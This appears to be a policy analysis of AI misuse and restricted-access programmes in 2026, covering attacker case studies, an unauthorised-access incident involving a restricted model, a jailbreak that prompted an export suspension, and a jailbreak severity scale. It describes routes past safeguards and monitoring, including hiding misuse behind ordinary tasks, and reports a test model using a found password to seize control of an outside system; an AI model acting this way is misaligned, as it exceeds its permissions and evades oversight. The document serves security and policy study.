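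The companies also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. A case that ends with a ban makes the company look vigilant. Stories about Chinese copying support American developers' requests for government help, and stories about filters that worked support the decision to sell Fable. The cases can still be true. Anthropic's technical details let security teams check parts of them, and Microsoft separately documented one of the Russian group's methods. But cases that a developer noticed only after the damage was done, or never noticed, are much less likely to appear.

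### Would vetting have kept them out?

Most of these attackers would have failed an honest application, if only because of where they lived. But some had the background that a vetting programme looks for. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations, including several government agencies. Two of its members were computing undergraduates, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. A student with the same record in a country where Anthropic does business would look like a good candidate for the tier open to individuals. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

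Identity checks would still have deterred some of the attackers, since nearly all of them tried to hide who or where they were. But the checks can be bypassed. One Russian-speaking group ran fake verification pages that let it take over the sessions of people who had just completed a real identity check for another service. A selfie proves that a real person was present during the check, but someone else may use the account afterward.

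Someone with a stolen key doesn't have to apply for access. Anthropic's cyber programme limits organisations' keys to seven days. Under that limit, the key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks would have stopped working within a week, unless the thieves still had access to the victim's systems and could take the new one. The group that ran the fake verification pages attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

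The recorded attackers got much of their help from abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI don't reserve for vetted users. Anthropic found that none of the break-ins depended on a wholly new kind of technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and the model did the scanning, programming and data sorting that used to need more people. CyberScoop similarly concluded that the attackers in OpenAI's October 2025 cases used AI to speed up methods they already had. Of the 832 accounts, 67% used Claude to develop malware and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

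Some of that malware work would now run into the filters on Anthropic's strongest models. But much of what a criminal needs looks like ordinary programming, and help with that would remain available even if only vetted users could get help writing exploits.

The exceptions are the cases in which restriction would matter most. The Chinese-speaking group's agents, working almost continuously, produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had seen with an exploit for an unknown flaw that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. Mythos-class models are furthest ahead of older ones at finding new flaws and developing exploits for them.

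None of the misuse in Anthropic's September cases involved Fable or Mythos, apart from one copying attempt. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and hackers who already had a working system on Opus had little reason to rebuild it. The cases also provide no evidence of what attackers would have done with an unguarded Mythos, because they never had one.

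Public access matters most for people with little skill. CrowdStrike described an attacker in Indonesia with limited technical ability who collected over 800 ready-made instruction files for Claude Code, mostly from public sources, and broke into several government domains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware. Guru and colleagues rated each of the 832 accounts for risk and found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28).

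Their most quoted result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Up to 35 of the risk score's 100 points also depend on how much the model and its interface could help with the request, so a more capable model would raise the score even if the attackers stayed the same.

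### Fraud and rarer, more severe harm

The number of users matters most clearly for fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, so a filter that checked one conversation at a time would flag little. Each additional studio that gets an account could deceive a similar number of people, and blocking exploit requests wouldn't stop it. OpenAI has found similar work on ChatGPT, including a romance and investment scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

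More output doesn't always mean more harm. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anybody read them. By contrast, the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 drew public comment from politicians in several countries. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and those reports helped OpenAI catch them. The operators got their results by impersonating a Peruvian education authority and deceiving schools.

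Biological misuse involves few people but could cause enormous harm. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also published five cases that worried it from its wider investigations, but said it doesn't claim the scientists meant any harm.

Anthropic's filters worked as intended in two of the five cases. They blocked a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, although the platform behind it then began sending such requests to a competitor's model. They also kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, where Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour.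 The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins with medical uses. The filters largely let them proceed, as Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from known weapons.

Doubling the number of ordinary customers would hardly change this kind of risk. The scientists already had laboratories and a reason to look for the best model, and they got around regional blocks to use it. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. That conclusion suits a company that already runs such programmes, but the cases support its premise that a filter can't reliably tell a vaccine project from a weapons project from the requests alone. An identity check couldn't either, because the scientists' credentials were real, so anyone running a vetted programme would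 have to judge their institutions and funders.

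## Failures of restricted access

Checking an applicant's institution deals with only part of the risk, because a vetted programme also depends on people the developer hasn't checked individually, including its partners' staff, the developer's own contractors and those contractors' suppliers. The best-documented failure involved a contractor and reportedly began on the day Anthropic announced its most restricted model.

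### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group met on a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models.

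One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, so already had a login. The group combined that access with details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models, and worked out where Anthropic was hosting Mythos. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the group hadn't needed a sophisticated attack.

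According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, intruders had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. The breach of LiteLLM allegedly stemmed from fake security credentials from one of its own suppliers, Delve. If that is right, a failure three companies away from Anthropic helped strangers reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

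The group used Mythos regularly but reportedly avoided security work, giving the model simple tasks such as building websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Its members said their motive was curiosity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they still had access on 23 April. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

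No known attack resulted, but only because the group chose not to attempt one. A monitor for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag, since building a website is a very ordinary use of a model.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. On 22 April it said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had detected nothing beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. These accounts all date from the first days of the investigation, before it had a result, so the start date, the route and the claim about other models rest on Bloomberg's source and the group's demonstration. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that it learned of the problem from outside the company.

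David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, went much further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. That is possible, since an intelligence service could recruit a contractor more easily than hobbyists could, but Lindner offered no evidence. The Discord group was also lucky that one of its members had a login.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's critical systems, was not part of Glasswing, according to Tech Brew (2026), so for those two weeks a group of hobbyists apparently had a model that the agency did not. Tech Brew also noted that Anthropic had published no full list of the organisations it had let in.

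### Organisations are not people

Anthropic described Glasswing by the number of organisations with access, which included 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and about 40 others. Lindner thought that thousands of people across these companies could probably use the model, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

A calculation supports him, although the rate in it is invented. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting someone else in, on purpose or by carelessness. If 50 partner organisations each had one user, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 0.5%. With 100 users each, it would be 39%, and with 1,000 each, over 99%, though the developer could truthfully report 50 partners in all three cases.

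A full count of the partners' staff would probably have missed the person involved in the April failure, who worked for a contractor that tests models. Anthropic needs such contractors before a launch, when outsiders have examined a model the least, so some outsiders will always have access before the first customer does.

### Insiders, suppliers and false customers

In the filing for its stock market launch in October 2026, Anthropic warned that people could seek jobs at the company under false identities to get at its secrets, and that outsiders could pressure its employees (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A background check might catch a false identity, but it can't identify someone who passes honestly and gives in to blackmail two years later.

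Outsiders can gain access without help from a disloyal employee by using stolen logins, such as the API keys that thieves took from paying customers. These thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Suppliers caused two more of Anthropic's problems in 2026, neither of which gave outsiders access to a restricted model. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October AI agents got into the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to areas such as sales, personnel and IT, and that the intruders reached no user messages, source code or model weights (Sabah, *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından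 hacklendi!*, 2026). The company closed off the access the same day and stopped using the software. Still, depending on what they contain, sales and personnel records could help an attacker choose which customer or employee to approach next.

In the other case, the models themselves reached the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four security tests in which this had happened, all built by the same outside partner, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The partner had instructions to disable internet access but left it on, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. In one session, an early model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of an outside organisation's system. When a developer relies on one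 supplier for many tasks, the same mistake can occur in all of them.

Dishonest customers may be the hardest to stop, because they have permission to use the model. Criminals have posed as security professionals before. In 2018 the US Department of Justice charged members of FIN7, a gang that stole more than 15 million payment card records. FIN7 recruited hackers through Combi Security, a front company that posed as a security-testing firm.

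Anthropic accepts small testing firms without formal accreditation if they have been registered for a year, publish information about their services, employ at least two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. A patient front company could meet most of these conditions, especially if it hired honest testers who didn't know who they were working for. The client reference would be harder to fake, and Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

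### How vetted groups grow

Developers have good reasons to let more people in, since leaving some organisations out also has drawbacks. Anthropic picked its new Glasswing partners in June partly because, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

| Date (2026) | Programme | Size or change |
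|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing | 12 named partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 others |
| April | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| 2 June | Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200 |
| August | Mythos 5 | Wider access through security companies' products |
| 6 October | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Absorbs Glasswing; three tiers open to applications |

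Glasswing grew fourfold in eight weeks. OpenAI began expanding its programme after only two months and checked individuals' identities automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In August, Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5's cyber abilities through partners' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), so some people could benefit from the model without going through Anthropic's checks themselves.

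According to Help Net Security, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its tiered programme, existing members moved to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, and did not need new approval for the models they already used. The tier allows up to 25 users per organisation. If that cap applies to the former Glasswing members, about 200 of them could have up to 5,000 users in total. Glasswing's published figures included no limit on the number of users.

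Red Team Access is capped at 75 users, but Defense Access has no default limit, and on a Team plan it covers every user. Anthropic suggests giving Defense Access to the whole security team and to developers whose work touches on security. At a large software company, one approval could cover thousands of people.

The programme could still grow far beyond this. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the rates in the worked example, 500,000 vetted users would produce one successful attack a year, as many as the guarded public release to 10 million people.

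This is too pessimistic because most new members would not get the full capability. The Defense Access filters cut Opus 5.5's success rate about eightfold on Anthropic's benchmark, so the programme could grow to about four million users before its misuse risk matched that of the public release. But with lighter checks, attackers would probably make up a larger share of users, and if that share rose tenfold, the break-even point would fall to about 400,000.

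### Rules on logins and records

Both companies tightened their login rules in the months after the April incident. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*, OpenAI began in May to require Advanced Account Security, a set of stricter login protections, for individuals using its most permissive cyber models. Organisations could instead attest that they used phishing-resistant sign-in. Phishing uses a fake page or message to trick someone into giving up a login. With a physical security key, the user's device signs a message that is valid only for the real website, so a fake page gets nothing that a thief can reuse.

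Anthropic requires developer platform customers in its Red Team Access and Specialized Access programs to turn off API keys. Its Defense Access program will stop accepting the keys on 15 December 2026, when it will also require phishing-resistant sign-in. Anthropic recommends a system in which a customer's software proves its identity through the customer's own cloud service and receives a short-lived pass, so there is no permanent key that someone could leave in published code.

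These rules would help a lot against the key thefts in Anthropic's September report. They would have helped less in April, when the contractor's login was genuine. A physical key makes it harder to share a login on a forum, but its owner can still sign in and let someone else use the session. Requiring company-controlled devices and limiting outgoing network traffic address that problem more directly, provided the developer also applies them to its own contractors.

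By default, Anthropic also limits approved companies to using the programme for their own security work. A company that wants to use it to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may not direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts, which would amount to reselling the model.

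Stored records, like the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps, help with failures that login rules miss. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit use of its more permissive models when data isn't stored, especially through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is asking and why.

Many banks and hospitals can't easily let an outside company keep their data. For them, Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and send any warnings to the customer, without anyone at Anthropic needing to look.

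Sending misuse warnings to the customer should work well for a bank with a stolen login, because the bank wants to know. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, or if the employee who reads the warnings is misusing the model. Any filters for the customer's tier still apply, but the tiers with the fewest filters depend most on someone noticing misuse afterwards. Anthropic could reduce this problem by also sending the most serious warnings to its own staff, though customers would lose some of the privacy they asked for.

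### Cobalt Strike

Security companies faced the same problem long before AI models could hack. Cobalt Strike, a program released in 2012, lets a security team act like an intruder inside its own network, sending commands to the machines it controls. Fortra, the American company that now sells it, screens buyers.

Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool sold only to screened buyers, mostly by cracking its licence protection and sharing copies. In 2022 Google's security researchers found 34 different cracked releases in circulation. Microsoft linked ransomware spread with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Others tried to buy a real licence. Krebs on Security reported in 2022, from leaked chats, that the Conti ransomware gang had set aside $60,000 for one, with about half going to a legitimate company that would buy it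 on the gang's behalf. Screening buyers doesn't prevent this kind of purchase if an approved buyer is willing to act for someone else.

In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security information-sharing group for health organisations, won a US court order that let them disrupt servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation against such servers. Police forces and companies flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies detected in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

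Fortra, which measured this large fall, has a commercial interest in the result. It counted only the copies it could see, and some criminals may have learned to hide theirs better or moved to other tools. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free alternative. The number of illicit copies can therefore fall much faster than the number of attacks. The crackdown also came more than ten years after the program's release, and the remaining fifth of the copies still worked.

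The comparison fits vetted AI access well in that the tool serves the same professions, is also dual-use, and attracted criminals who cracked it, bought it through a middleman or switched to a substitute. Any of these could happen with a model. For example, someone who can't get Mythos might turn to a downloadable model with weaker safeguards.

The comparison with Cobalt Strike is much weaker when it comes to regaining control after access leaks. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike runs on the criminal's own machines, and Fortra can't turn it off. Anyone misusing a hosted model needs the developer's servers for every answer. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June to comply with US export restrictions. It could cut off one contractor far more easily, once it knew which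 one. The April group reportedly kept its access for two weeks because, as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic didn't know about it.

Restricted access loses its advantage if somebody steals the model's weights. Anthropic delayed training its next large model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft, according to Hindustan Times. A company can recover from a stolen login within hours, so it makes sense to spend far more on guarding the weights than on any single account.

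### Dangerous pathogens

US controls on dangerous pathogens provide a longer record of how approved insiders behave. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with authorised access to anthrax at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters and had acted alone.

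Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, no application form would have stopped the attacker. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical records already contained information that should have disqualified him, had anyone checked them.

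In 2002 Congress required laboratories holding the most dangerous biological agents to register, and required everyone with access to those agents to pass an FBI check. Since 2012 the rules for the highest-risk agents have required laboratories to keep assessing people after they are approved. The AI programmes do little of this. Anthropic requires background checks for its two upper tiers, but it only asks customers to attest that they carry out the checks.

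The number of laboratories grew quickly after the attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that registered laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment had increased from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It found that no agency was responsible for assessing their combined risk. The GAO reasoned that each additional laboratory adds some risk, and that new ones with less experienced staff add disproportionately more. A vetted AI programme that expands from famous technology companies to hospitals and water utilities could run into the same problem.

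However, the GAO was worried about accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and deliberate attacks did not increase as the number of laboratories grew. If roughly 10,000 people a year have had approved access since 2003, there have been about 230,000 person-years without a known attack by any of them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 attack per 77,000 person-years. The worked example's invented figure of 1 would-be attacker per 100,000 vetted users is similar. But that figure would be optimistic for the AI programmes, because most of their members go through much lighter checks than an FBI review, and many more people want to break into computers than want to spread a disease.

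Pathogen labs and hosted models also differ in what an insider can take. A stolen pathogen is even harder to recall than a cracked program, since one sample can be grown into any amount. A dishonest user of a hosted model can take only what the model writes, such as an exploit, and each request can leave a record. But a vetted user can lend a login to someone on another continent, while a scientist has to be inside a guarded building to remove a sample.

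## What happened when access was opened and closed in 2026

Access to the strongest AI models opened, closed and opened again in under three months of 2026, while the rules on dangerous pathogens have changed over more than twenty years. Each change in access was a kind of natural experiment, an event that alters one condition for outside reasons, so that before and after can be compared. If more users mean more misuse, some sign of it might appear around the days when millions of people gained or lost access to a model.

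| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any customer for Fable 5, with safeguards; Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both | No customer |
| 26 June | Commerce approved a partial return of Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
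| 26 June | OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers approved by the government |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Any customer |

Fable 5 was on general sale for a little over three days, then unavailable for about 18.

### How the suspension came about

The suspension began with Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according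 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes, and offered no details of the threat. Late that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one named company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that applying such controls to an AI model and access to it was unprecedented.

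The licence requirement covered all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A rule about who may use a model is much easier to apply when the developer knows who the users are. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The public, most of whom Anthropic had never checked, had to wait until the controls were removed, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

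### Weaker models found the same flaws

Anthropic then tried the same work on less capable models. Several of them, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested reproduced the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025.

If that is right, the marginal risk of this technique, used on these flaws, was about zero, and Fable 5 would not have added any attacks by this route, however many customers it had.

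The replication doesn't show how dangerous the technique was in general, because the task was too easy to separate the models. The large differences between Anthropic's models appear on harder work. For example, the unguarded Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into full exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. It would have been more useful to test Amazon's technique on those crashes. A success rate near 8.8% would have meant that the technique unlocked nothing new, while a rate near 88.4% would have meant that Amazon had found something serious, even though it demonstrated it on a trivial task. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but the only test it describes used the flaws in the report.

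The flaws were also a poor test of Fable 5's best abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described them as minor and previously known, so they may have appeared in a model's training data. Anthropic doesn't give success rates for the weaker models either, or say how much guidance they had. Confirming a flaw after someone has pointed to the right part of a program is much easier than finding it.

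Anthropic's account of the incident also conflicts somewhat with its own rules. It described what Amazon got as routine defensive work and said it fell among the probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. That description fits the search for flaws. But after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the filters are for, and it includes exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should refuse. By that list, the safeguards failed in one case, even though the failure added no risk. Much of the argument that followed arose because one side was talking about the failure and the other about the risk.

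### What each side argued

The letter gave no specific reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later referred to "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that a bypass that lets someone use a cyberweapon is serious, according to Tom's Hardware.

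An official also told Axios that the government left other models alone because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. On this view, the weaker models' success doesn't matter, because the government was worried about what else might come through the same gap. That worry is reasonable, and the missing Firefox test would have addressed it, but the government doesn't seem to have waited for such a test. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review came before the order and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

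Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in law. Members of Congress also raised questions about this use of export law in an 18 June letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

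Amazon's spokesperson told reporters only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it remained unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

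Several security specialists sided with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She thought the response was far out of proportion to the report, because the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, don't also pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

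Their judgement concerns one report and doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were sound. Before the launch, AISI's experts had got Fable 5 to carry out some multi-step malicious work after about two days. That result was arguably more worrying than Amazon's, but nobody suspended the model over it.

### A disputed report about China

Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks its products inside China. The distillation campaigns show that determined users can get around that block.

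Reports disagree about how the group got in. According to Fortune's summary (2026), the suspected group used the same jailbreak that Amazon found, which would be a failure of the guarded public release. The Washington Post's account, which Gizmodo summarised, concerned the vetted programme. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One of them was apparently a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China.

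A leak through a jailbreak would be an argument for vetting users, while a leak through an approved partner would be an argument that the vetting was too light. The public evidence isn't good enough to show which happened, or whether any Chinese group used the model at all.

### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure comes from tests on that specific technique, so it doesn't cover variations. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension.

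The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request too, the user gets much the same help as before. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the filter probably added very little safety, and it inconvenienced honest programmers. The filter would matter more if the bypass technique could also have helped with harder work, but nobody has publicly measured whether it could. Three months later, Anthropic let any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which allowed some of what had required a bypass in June.

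DW reported that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score four things and add the scores:

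- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different attacks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester is keeping confidential, gets zero.

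Assessors can raise the final rating above the sum if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower the rating. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

The number of users matters more when a jailbreak is easier for attackers to find. The guarded release in the worked example had 1,000 would-be attackers. If one tester finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer, none of the 1,000 has it, and doubling the number of customers adds no risk from that jailbreak. If someone posts it online, all 1,000 have it, and the number of added attacks grows in proportion to the number of attackers with accounts.

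However, the scale doesn't count users, so a published technique gets the same score on a model with 50 partner organisations as on one with millions of customers, although the second situation is far more dangerous. The scale also adds its component scores, whereas the formula for added successes multiplies its terms, so a powerful jailbreak that only one honest person knows can still get a high total. That is a sensible precaution, because a single post can raise discoverability from zero to the maximum in an afternoon.

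The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell. In December 2021, before anyone else could find that flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. The baseline can also shift when another company releases a model with weak safeguards. Each such release makes later jailbreaks look milder, which builds the "boiling frog" problem into the scoring rule.

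By this rule the Amazon finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's replication is right. Readers may reasonably notice that the company at the centre of the dispute drafted the scale that would rate the finding at zero. The rule is still defensible, and it treats the case as the literature on marginal risk would. Security teams already use a similar tool, CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in two decades of experience with it. One lesson is probably that severity isn't the same as danger. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that a security team can't tell from a CVSS score alone which flaws attackers are actually using.

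### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers at the administration's request. It didn't name them. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials hadn't finished designing it.

OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limit because Sol might have unforeseen abilities, especially in combination with other tools. The company expected a wider release within weeks and said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

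The government limited Sol because of what it might be able to do, though nobody had reported a jailbreak of it. A specific finding had triggered the earlier action against Fable 5. A person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that it was effectively a licensing regime, because companies would no longer risk crossing the White House. OpenAI's release two weeks later fits that prediction.

### Did attacks change when access did?

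Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the most useful public figures, covering January 2025 to August 2026. It separates zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker discloses them, from n-days, which they exploit afterwards.

| Flaws that attackers exploited | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
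| Zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| N-days, monthly average (by subtraction) | 2.5 | 7 |
| Rated high risk by Google, total | 28 in 12 months | 75 in 8 months |

Exploitation clearly rose, and most of the growth was in attacks on already disclosed flaws (n-days). Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to quickly turn patches and published details into attacks. Restricting Mythos would have done little to prevent that, because Mythos 5 was only slightly better at reproducing known flaws than Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy.

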